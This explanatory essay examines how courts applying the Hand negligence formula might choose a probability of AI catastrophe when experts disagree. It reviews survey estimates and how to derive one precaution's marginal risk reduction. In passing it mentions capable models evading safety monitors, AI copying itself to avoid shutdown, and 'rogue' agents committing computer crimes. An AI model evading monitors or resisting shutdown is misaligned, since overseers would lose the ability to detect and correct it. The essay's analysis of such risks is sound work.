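# Choosing a probability estimate when experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk

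## Where the probability figure enters a negligence case

Negligence means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. It is the most common claim in American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, and it applies to AI developers. If a developer skips a safety measure and harm follows, a court may have to decide whether a careful developer would have paid for the measure. One well-known test compares the measure's cost with the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A rough estimate of the probability is enough for most accidents. But credible experts disagree by factors of thousands about the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event that causes mass death or comparable loss, and the choice of estimate can decide the case.

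People injured in the United States bear the cost themselves unless they can shift it to someone else. To do that through a negligence claim, a plaintiff must generally show an injury, a duty of care the defendant owed, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the injury (Jaeger, *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, 2025). Breach means that the defendant acted unreasonably, and most of the argument about probability belongs under this element. Other kinds of tort liability may also reach AI developers, but *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only one that clearly applies to them under existing law.

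### The Hand formula

The cost comparison is named after Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge Anna C was moored at a crowded New York pier, carrying flour. A tug's crew adjusted her mooring lines badly, six barges broke adrift, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the Anna C's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the bargee, the attendant who should have been aboard, had left 21 hours earlier. She sank, and the court had to decide whether her owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended.

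Hand went through a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He proposed that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). In his words, "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P." Omitting a precaution is negligent, then, if

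B < P × L

Suppose a $100 repair would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a $50,000 loss. The repair reduces the expected loss by $500, so skipping it is negligent. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the repair reduces the expected loss by $50, and skipping it is reasonable.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He pointed to the short January days, the wartime traffic and the constant shifting of barges, and held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. In a 1949 opinion, Hand seemed to doubt that anyone could measure the variables at all. He allowed that one might in theory estimate probability from statistics, "if any statistics were available, they never are" (quoted in Gilles 2001, *On Determining Negligence*).

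Jaeger later defined P more precisely, as the increase in the probability of harm when the precaution is missing. For an AI developer, this is the marginal risk reduction, meaning the amount by which one precaution by one defendant lowers the probability of catastrophe. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Its 2010 Restatement includes Hand's three variables as the "primary factors" in judging reasonable care.

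Multiplying P by L obscures the difference between two steps that Gilles separates, finding the facts and weighing them. How likely an accident was, how bad it would have been and how burdensome the precaution would have been are questions of fact, even when nobody can answer them in numbers. Whether the precaution was worth the burden is a value judgment. Gilles imagines a surgeon who could have ordered $1,000 of tests to avoid a 1% chance that a patient would lose the use of a leg. Everyone may agree on those facts and still disagree about whether the surgeon should have ordered the tests. The formula gives an answer by itself only when both sides of the comparison are in dollars.

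### How far courts use it

Most juries never hear of the formula. Wisconsin's standard instruction, reprinted in CALI's *Negligence* (a chapter in a free casebook), defines ordinary care as "the care which a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances." According to Gilles, trial judges typically give jurors the reasonable-person test with little or no explanation, while appeal courts and the Restatements interpret the same test in terms of costs and benefits. The jury then returns a general verdict, which finds for one side without giving reasons, so nobody outside the jury room learns what probability the jurors had in mind, if any.

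The main exception is the design-defect case, in which a plaintiff argues that a manufacturer should have designed a product more safely. Gilles notes that judges in these cases routinely tell juries to weigh risk against utility. Ramakrishnan points out that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. If a state classified AI models as products, judges there could explicitly tell juries to weigh a model's risk against its utility.

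Courts do the actual arithmetic mostly on appeal, and usually where the numbers are easy. Jaeger gives the example of a 1988 case, *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corp.* The bank checked signatures on only a small random share of checks, and a customer who lost money to forgeries argued that it should have examined them all. That would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few if any more forgeries, so the appeal court ruled for the bank. A year earlier, in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run*, another federal appeal court had explained that such cases are rare because the parties do not ordinarily give juries the information needed to quantify the variables. As a result, it said, jurors might be "intuiting rather than measuring" them for years to come.

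Scholars disagree about how much the formula matters. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, bases a proposal for AI liability on the formula and writes that courts "often rely" on it. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'* (2003), finds that courts seldom mention it, rarely apply it, and almost never reach results it explains. Gilles reports that judicial opinions in a majority of states recognize the balancing approach and that no state's cases clearly reject it. Wright and Gilles can both be right, since judges may endorse a test in principle but rarely use it to decide cases. Htin's claim that courts often rely on the formula is hard to defend as a description of trials.

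Even so, the probability of harm seems to matter to people who have never heard of the formula. Jaeger ran five experiments in which 1,046 participants read simple accident cases, with B, P and L given in plain language, and judged whether the defendant had acted unreasonably. Participants were harsher when B was less than P × L, as the formula predicts. But a higher P also made them harsher whether or not the precaution was worth its cost, and the effect persisted when Jaeger told them exactly what the cost-benefit analysis recommended. P had more influence than either of the other variables. These results fit a rival theory, which legal scholars trace to Kant, that it is wrong to impose a significant risk on others without their consent. The strictest version leaves out the cost of the precaution. Applying it still requires a probability, because someone has to decide which risks are significant.

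These were written vignettes, and the participants knew P. None of them had to choose between experts who disagreed about it.

### Who decides what

The trial judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care and what evidence the jury may hear, including expert evidence. The jury finds the facts and decides breach, unless reasonable minds could not differ about breach, in which case the judge decides it. Under the formula, jurors estimate P, L and B and then weigh them. Gilles shows that Hand wanted jurors to do both, because he regarded the weighing as a small act of lawmaking that ought to follow the community's standards. The plaintiff must prove breach by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not that the defendant breached the duty.

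Fathom, an AI policy group, worries that jurors with no technical training may have to judge, years later, whether a company chose sensible tests and safeguards in a field that was new at the time.

*Carroll Towing* was an admiralty case tried without a jury, so the appeal court could work from the judge's written findings of fact. A jury's general verdict gives an appeal court much less to examine, and the rules largely confine review to manifest errors. Courts still set aside a surprisingly high percentage of the jury verdicts that losing parties appeal, according to a study by Theodore Eisenberg and Kevin Clermont that Gilles cites. In an AI case, a probability is most likely to appear in writing in a judge's ruling on expert evidence, in the findings of a judge who sits without a jury, or in an opinion on appeal. If a jury decides the case, there may be no record of the figure.

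### Where a catastrophe probability could come up

A lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to do much good. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that victims can collect no more than the developer has, so the threat of damages gives a company no extra reason to avoid harms that would bankrupt it many times over. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they think full liability would be unfair. The probability of catastrophe is therefore more likely to matter in a lawsuit filed before one happens.

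The probability figure is most likely to enter a negligence case through a suit over an injury smaller than a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. A business that lost its computers could argue that better containment would also have guarded against far worse outcomes, and that those outcomes belong on the P × L side of the comparison. The developer has a serious reply, because courts generally limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. A plaintiff who relies on the risk of mass death would therefore have to show that the wrecked computers resulted from the same danger.

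A plaintiff might also claim punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Most states require more than carelessness for these, such as conscious disregard of a known danger, and a developer's own internal estimate of the risk could be damaging evidence. Or a plaintiff might ask for an injunction, an order to stop an activity or make it safer, which a judge decides without a jury. If the feared harm has not yet happened, the argument for an injunction depends mostly on how probable that harm is.

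As far as public reports show, no court had set a probability of catastrophe in an AI negligence case by early December 2026. Most of the litigation so far concerns injuries to individuals. The best-known early case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a boy's suicide after he became dependent on a chatbot. The court let the negligence claim proceed, but the parties agreed to settle it and four related cases (Ramakrishnan). In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced new negligence suits against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to users' mental health. Families were still fighting such cases in San Francisco on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. In such cases the relevant P is the chance that a chatbot will harm one of its users.

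Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Of these claims, Iowa's comes closest to the kind of risk for which an estimated probability of catastrophe might matter.

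Many AI cases may end before the court reaches breach, where it would weigh a precaution against a risk. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defense that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and did not owe anyone a warning that might have stopped the attack. If the court accepts that argument, it will not need to decide breach.

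### The worked case

Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without taking a precaution that would have cost $500 million. The model injures someone, who sues for negligence and argues that the same precaution would also have lowered the risk of a catastrophe. Assume that the court accepts this argument as relevant, that duty and causation are not in dispute, and that the plaintiff's injury is too small to affect the calculation. Both sides agree, for the purposes of the trial, that a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss. B is then $500 million and L is $10 trillion, so the two sides dispute only P.

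The break-even probability is the marginal risk reduction at which the precaution just pays for itself. Rearranging the formula gives B divided by L:

$500 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

The developer was negligent to omit the precaution if and only if it would have lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000. Five qualified experts testify, and each gives a different figure.

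| Expert | Marginal risk reduction (P) | Expected loss avoided (P × L) | Breach, if B is $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | $1 million | No |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | $10 million | No |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | No |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Yes |

On the first three experts' figures, the precaution costs more than the loss it would be expected to prevent, so the developer did not breach its duty by leaving it out. On the fourth and fifth experts' figures, the expected loss prevented is at least twenty times the cost of the precaution, so the developer is in breach.

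## The estimates experts give and why they differ

The five experts in the worked case differ by a factor of 100,000, and real experts can differ by more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction in the next five years, which ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Nearly all published estimates are of total catastrophe probability, the chance that AI from any source causes a catastrophe within a stated period. They are also subjective probabilities, measures of a person's degree of belief, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count.

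### Recent surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all living people die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two futures. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert's estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates for those years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

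Neither set of figures is an overall forecast, which would also require the probability of each future. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but the institute corrected this after critics showed that the experts had been asked a different question.

The 2026 survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters were more worried than experts on this question, despite their reputation for being less worried about AI.

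Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also used a fairly low threshold for catastrophe. Late in 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons in between. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarize experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

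People who work on AI safety give some of the highest estimates. In February 2026, leaders in the field who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey on the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34.1%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

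Estimates from well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It also warns that these people do not all mean the same thing by "doom."

### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough exercise is now four years old. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these median forecasts for AI:

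| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive ("extinction") | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive ("extinction") | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

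The tournament's forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2026 panel's experts, asked about the same 10% threshold, gave 2% or 10% by 2100, depending on the scenario, compared with 12% in the tournament. Different people answered, so this is only weak evidence that opinion has held steady since 2022.

Medians also hide the disagreement within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

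### How much of the gap comes from the question

The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters gave median estimates for extinction by 2100 that differ by a factor of 8. Quoting their answers to different questions can make the two groups look far more divided. For example, the AI experts' estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 (12%) is 120,000 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2030 (0.0001%). The rest of that apparent gap, beyond the factor of 8, comes from comparing different events and dates.

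The groups also disagree more about the same event when the date is earlier. Their median estimates for extinction differ 200-fold for 2030, about 37-fold for 2050 and 8-fold for 2100. A lawsuit over a model that will be in use for only a few years might therefore depend on the period the two groups disagree about most.

Much of the apparent conflict between the recent surveys comes from their different thresholds for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% includes events that cause $100 billion in losses, while the panel's 0.08% to 1%, for roughly the same period to 2030, includes only events that kill about 800 million people or more. The panel also considered a smaller event, with about 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened by 2050. Together these imply about a 15% chance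 by 2031, which is not far from 21.5%.

Some questions also ask people to assume that advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which left the experts' median six times as high as the superforecasters'.

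Adding "or disempowerment" to a question broadens it, and respondents interpret the broader question differently. One person in the summit survey put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control. A court might assign those outcomes different values of L as well as P.

People can easily get the time frame wrong when they repeat an estimate. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans "within the next decade." Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes this accurately but then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

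The way a question is asked can also change estimates greatly. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X." According to titotal, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. Because the institute changed two things at once, the result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the examples. An institute employee suggested in a comment that experts' estimates may be steadier because many experts already had settled views, but this is a guess until someone runs the test on experts.

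### What the experts really disagree about

Some disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question and has time to think. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, mostly superforecasters, and gave them eight weeks to find out why they differed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the study is useful for understanding the causes of the gap, but not for measuring how divided experts are in general.

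The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments was not the main cause of the disagreement. Unfamiliarity may explain some disagreement elsewhere. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety.

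The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to get far beyond human ability, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics.

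Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about speed. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome and the skeptics gave 30%. That near-agreement is unlikely to help a court, which will usually care about years or decades.

These differences reflected different habits of reasoning. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Such arguments can produce estimates that are too high or too low. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages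 and multiplying. Silver probably erred by treating the stages as independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive one was more likely to survive the next. An AI risk estimate that multiplies a chain of probabilities can contain the same error, and small differences at each step can change the result by several orders of magnitude.

More evidence may not bring the experts' estimates closer soon. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds, such as whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of the best of these questions to narrow the gap between estimates by only about 5%.

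### Who gets asked

A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, without giving a date. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range when the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the question before the event began. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are also likely to be worried about it.

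The tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts but only 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where human extinction from AI has long been a prominent concern. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields.

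Narayanan and Kapoor think selection pushes the published figures up. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasting as a hobby attracts people who already worry about extinction. Selection could also push figures down. Superforecasters earn the title on short-range questions, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy, and that habit may make their estimates too low if AI changes things quickly.

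People who study a danger may worry because of what they have learned, so a worried group is not necessarily wrong. But a party to a lawsuit can get a high or low figure by choosing which group to cite.

### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that nobody can justify any particular figure to a skeptic. A car insurer can justify its figures with the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor say neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

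Theory can sometimes take the place of records of past catastrophes. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be for its impact to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI and its governance will develop, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. A court might still trust that judgment if the forecaster had a good track record.

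Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records cannot help either. Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of a better score than G.

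Let ε stand for G's minimum, here 0.01. G makes a mistake only on the fraction ε of events that fall below it. On those events, F's average advantage is about ε under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about ε × ε, or ε². Luck also affects the scores, and with N forecasts its effect on the average is about √(0.1/N). For luck to become small compared with ε²,

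N must be roughly 1/ε⁴ = 100 million

Under the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome, F's advantage is only about ε³, and N rises to roughly 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These numbers depend heavily on the setup, in which F and G answer different questions and only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. If they answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, a few thousand questions would usually be enough to expose G. But nobody has thousands of settled questions about events resembling AI extinction. The argument therefore rests mostly on the lack of a reference class, and the calculation exaggerates the problem.

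Scoring rules treat underestimates and overestimates of a rare event's probability differently. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives the event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who gives it 1% loses very little if it does not. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an uncertain forecaster has reason to choose the high end of the range.

An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, who had previously worked for the institute, argued in a published reply that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. The employee also argued that a word like "negligible," which Narayanan and Kapoor use themselves, is harder to interpret or check than a percentage, and that people can make useful forecasts of events with no obvious reference class. On December 15, 2021, the combined Metaculus forecast was a 34% chance that Russia would invade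 Ukraine before 2023. The forecast reached 70% by February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion, and Russia invaded on February 24.

The reply makes a good case for stating beliefs as numbers and watching how they change, but it is less helpful to a court choosing between numbers. The Ukraine forecast doubled over two months, and events settled the question within weeks. Estimates of AI risk can differ by factors of thousands, and the question may not be settled for decades.

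Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at governments, which they say must justify restrictions on liberty to people who reasonably disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. A negligence case involves both a company's decision and the state's judgment of it. The company might reasonably have used a rough estimate, but the court is part of the state and owes the losing side a reason for relying on one estimate over another. Whether a judge would let a jury hear such figures is a separate question of evidence law.

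### What near-term accuracy shows

When the Forecasting Research Institute published its 2025 accuracy report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The report found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who used these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that they outperformed subject experts. The tournament's results so far give a court no good reason to do so.

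Equal accuracy on these questions does not make the two groups equally reliable about 2100. The questions covered developments over less than three years in subjects such as carbon capture, bioweapons and AI benchmarks. Many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. A person could do well on such questions without any insight into an unprecedented catastrophe.

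The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. Across four measures, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to discount their views on the risk of catastrophe, because the skeptics in the 2023 project already expected powerful AI this century and still thought catastrophe very unlikely.

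Another measure, reciprocal scoring, gives only weak support for lower estimates. For distant dates, the tournament used it to reward people for predicting what other participants would forecast. Hadshar reports that the fifth of AI experts who did this best had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts mainly by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who are a small group and often talk to one another.

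The institute's most direct test found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. People who worry about AI can predict its progress well, but doing so does not test their estimates of the risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group whose median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly right. Three-quarters of the group gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

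More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. The institute says it will still be unclear how much a good record on the 2030 questions should count as evidence that forecasts for 2100 are accurate.

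## Total risk of catastrophe versus the reduction one precaution buys

A plaintiff who claims that an AI developer was careless has to name a precaution the developer should have taken. That precaution might reduce the risk of catastrophe by an amount thousands of times smaller than the total probabilities given in expert surveys. A court therefore could not decide whether the developer was careless from a forecast of the total risk alone, even a perfectly accurate one.

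### The untaken precaution

The torts scholar Michael Green writes that a risk-benefit test requires "some identified, untaken precaution" (quoted in Guttel, *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, 2007). Grady, in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence*, gives the example of a dam with a 110-foot wall that overflows. The plaintiff argues that the owner should have built the wall to 120 feet, and need not argue about the danger of dams in general. The court compares the cost of the extra ten feet with the flood damage they could be expected to prevent.

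Economists usually trace this marginal version of the formula to Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*. Brown's model looks for the level of care that minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of the accidents that still happen. If a defendant spends x on care, and P(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, the total is x + P(x) × L. Below the best level of care, another dollar spent saves more than a dollar of expected harm, so a defendant who stopped there was careless. Writing ΔP for the marginal risk reduction, omitting a precaution is negligent if

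B < ΔP × L

Feldman and Kim (2002), in *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, give an example with a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss and a $40 precaution that halves the chance. The precaution reduces the expected loss from $100 to $50, so it is worth buying. At $70 it would not be, but someone using Hand's simpler version of the rule would still buy it, because that version compares the price with the full $100 expected loss. The simpler version is reliable only when the precaution removes the risk completely.

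The Restatement is less exact. Section 3, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reprints, refers to the burden of precautions "to eliminate or reduce the risk of harm," which fits comparing that burden with the reduction in risk. But the section also refers to the likelihood that the person's conduct will cause harm, and a plaintiff's lawyer might read this as allowing a comparison with the whole risk of releasing a model. That reading overstates the precaution's benefit, because some of the risk would have remained even with it.

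The plaintiff chooses which precaution to allege, and the choice affects both B and ΔP, but causation limits the choice to precautions that would have prevented the injury. Suppose that 120 feet is the best height for Grady's dam, but only a wall of at least 125 feet would have held back the flood. A plaintiff who argues for a 120-foot wall can prove breach and still lose, because the flood would have overflowed that wall too. To win, the plaintiff has to argue for a wall of at least 125 feet, even though the feet above 120 cost more than they save, and show that the whole addition to the existing 110 feet was still worth its cost. Someone suing over an AI injury has the same problem if the measure that would have prevented the injury is much larger than the one that most cheaply reduces the risk of catastrophe.

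Plaintiffs can also combine precautions. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, imagines a railroad whose locomotives set fire to crops. Spark arresters would cost $50,000 and save $40,000, and a water tank would cost $15,000 and save $12,500, so neither is worth buying alone. Together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500, because each makes the other more useful. AI safeguards might work in the same way. For example, a monitor that detects misbehavior and a system for shutting the model down each have little value without the other.

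### From a survey figure to a marginal one

A survey estimate of the total risk of AI catastrophe includes the risk from other developers' systems, including systems not yet built, and the risk that would remain even if the defendant had taken the precaution. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, says that a jury would have to decide what risk the people who trained and deployed a particular system should have seen in it, which is a different question from the global probability of extinction from AI.

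Medical cases involve a similar distinction. In *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, Simons (2023) describes a doctor whose late diagnosis raises a patient's risk of death from 30% to 45%. The added 15 percentage points bear on whether the doctor was negligent, since the patient faced the other 30% anyway. If the patient dies, whether the delay caused the death is a separate question, and Simons puts that chance at 15 out of 45, or one in three. A court that used the one-in-three figure to decide whether the doctor was negligent would greatly exaggerate how much a prompt diagnosis could have reduced the patient's risk.

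Converting a survey figure takes two more estimates. Suppose an expert puts the total catastrophe probability at 5%, attributes 1% of that risk to the defendant's system, and thinks the precaution would have cut the system's share by 2%. Then

5% × 1% × 2% = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

With the $10 trillion loss from the worked case, the three stages look like this:

| Event | Probability | Expected loss |
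|---|---|---|
| AI from any source causes a catastrophe | 1 in 20 | $500 billion |
| The defendant's system causes it | 1 in 2,000 | $5 billion |
| The defendant's system causes it, and the precaution would have prevented it | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |

The precaution costs $500 million, five times the $100 million it would be expected to save, so the developer did not breach its duty by omitting it. If the court mistakenly used the 5% total risk, the precaution would seem to be worth $500 billion, a thousand times its cost. Almost any safety measure would pass that test, even one that did not reduce the risk.

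The 2% is a relative reduction in the system's risk, from 0.05% to 0.049%. If a witness says that a safeguard "cuts the risk by 2%", jurors could easily take that to mean two percentage points, which is forty times the system's entire risk.

Each estimate also has to be conditional on the one before it. The last estimate is the share of catastrophes *caused by this system* that the precaution would have stopped. A monitor might catch 20% of a model's ordinary misbehavior but a much smaller share when a capable model is trying to evade the monitor. Using the 20% figure would then overstate the benefit.

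### How disagreement multiplies or cancels

Two experts who differ moderately about each estimate can end up very far apart:

| Estimate | Plaintiff's expert | Developer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Total catastrophe probability | 10% | 1% |
| Share from the defendant's system | 5% | 0.5% |
| Relative reduction from the precaution | 20% | 2% |
| Marginal risk reduction | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
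| Expected loss avoided | $10 billion | $10 million |

They differ by a factor of 10 on each line and by a factor of 1,000 on the product. The fourth and second experts in the worked case gave these same figures, so a spread that wide doesn't necessarily mean the witnesses have wildly different views about AI. Asking each witness for the three estimates separately would show where they disagree. Some of those disagreements may be easier to settle than the one over the total. For example, a developer can test a model with and without a safeguard, although the results may not carry over to a catastrophe.

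If the two experts agree on the last two estimates but still differ tenfold about the total, their marginal figures will also differ tenfold. Their dispute over the total therefore still matters when the precaution's benefit is compared with a fixed sum of money. With a 1% share and a 2% reduction, the $500 million precaution breaks even at a total of 25%, and one expert's total could easily be above that and the other's below.

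The total risk cancels out when we compare two precautions. If one cuts the system's risk by 20% for $500 million and another cuts it by 15% for $100 million, the cheaper one removes more risk per dollar whether the total is 50% or 0.5%. If a developer had already decided to spend $500 million on safety, critics could therefore argue that it spent the money badly, using evidence that optimists and pessimists both accept.

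Experts' disagreements can also offset one another. A pessimist who puts the total risk at 50% may think advanced AI is so hard to control that the precaution would cut the risk by only 0.2%. An optimist who puts the total at 0.5% may expect the same precaution to cut it by 20%. If both attribute 1% of the total to the defendant, both estimate that the precaution would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A lawyer who hires the most worried expert may therefore not get the highest estimate of that reduction.

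### Precautions that create other risks

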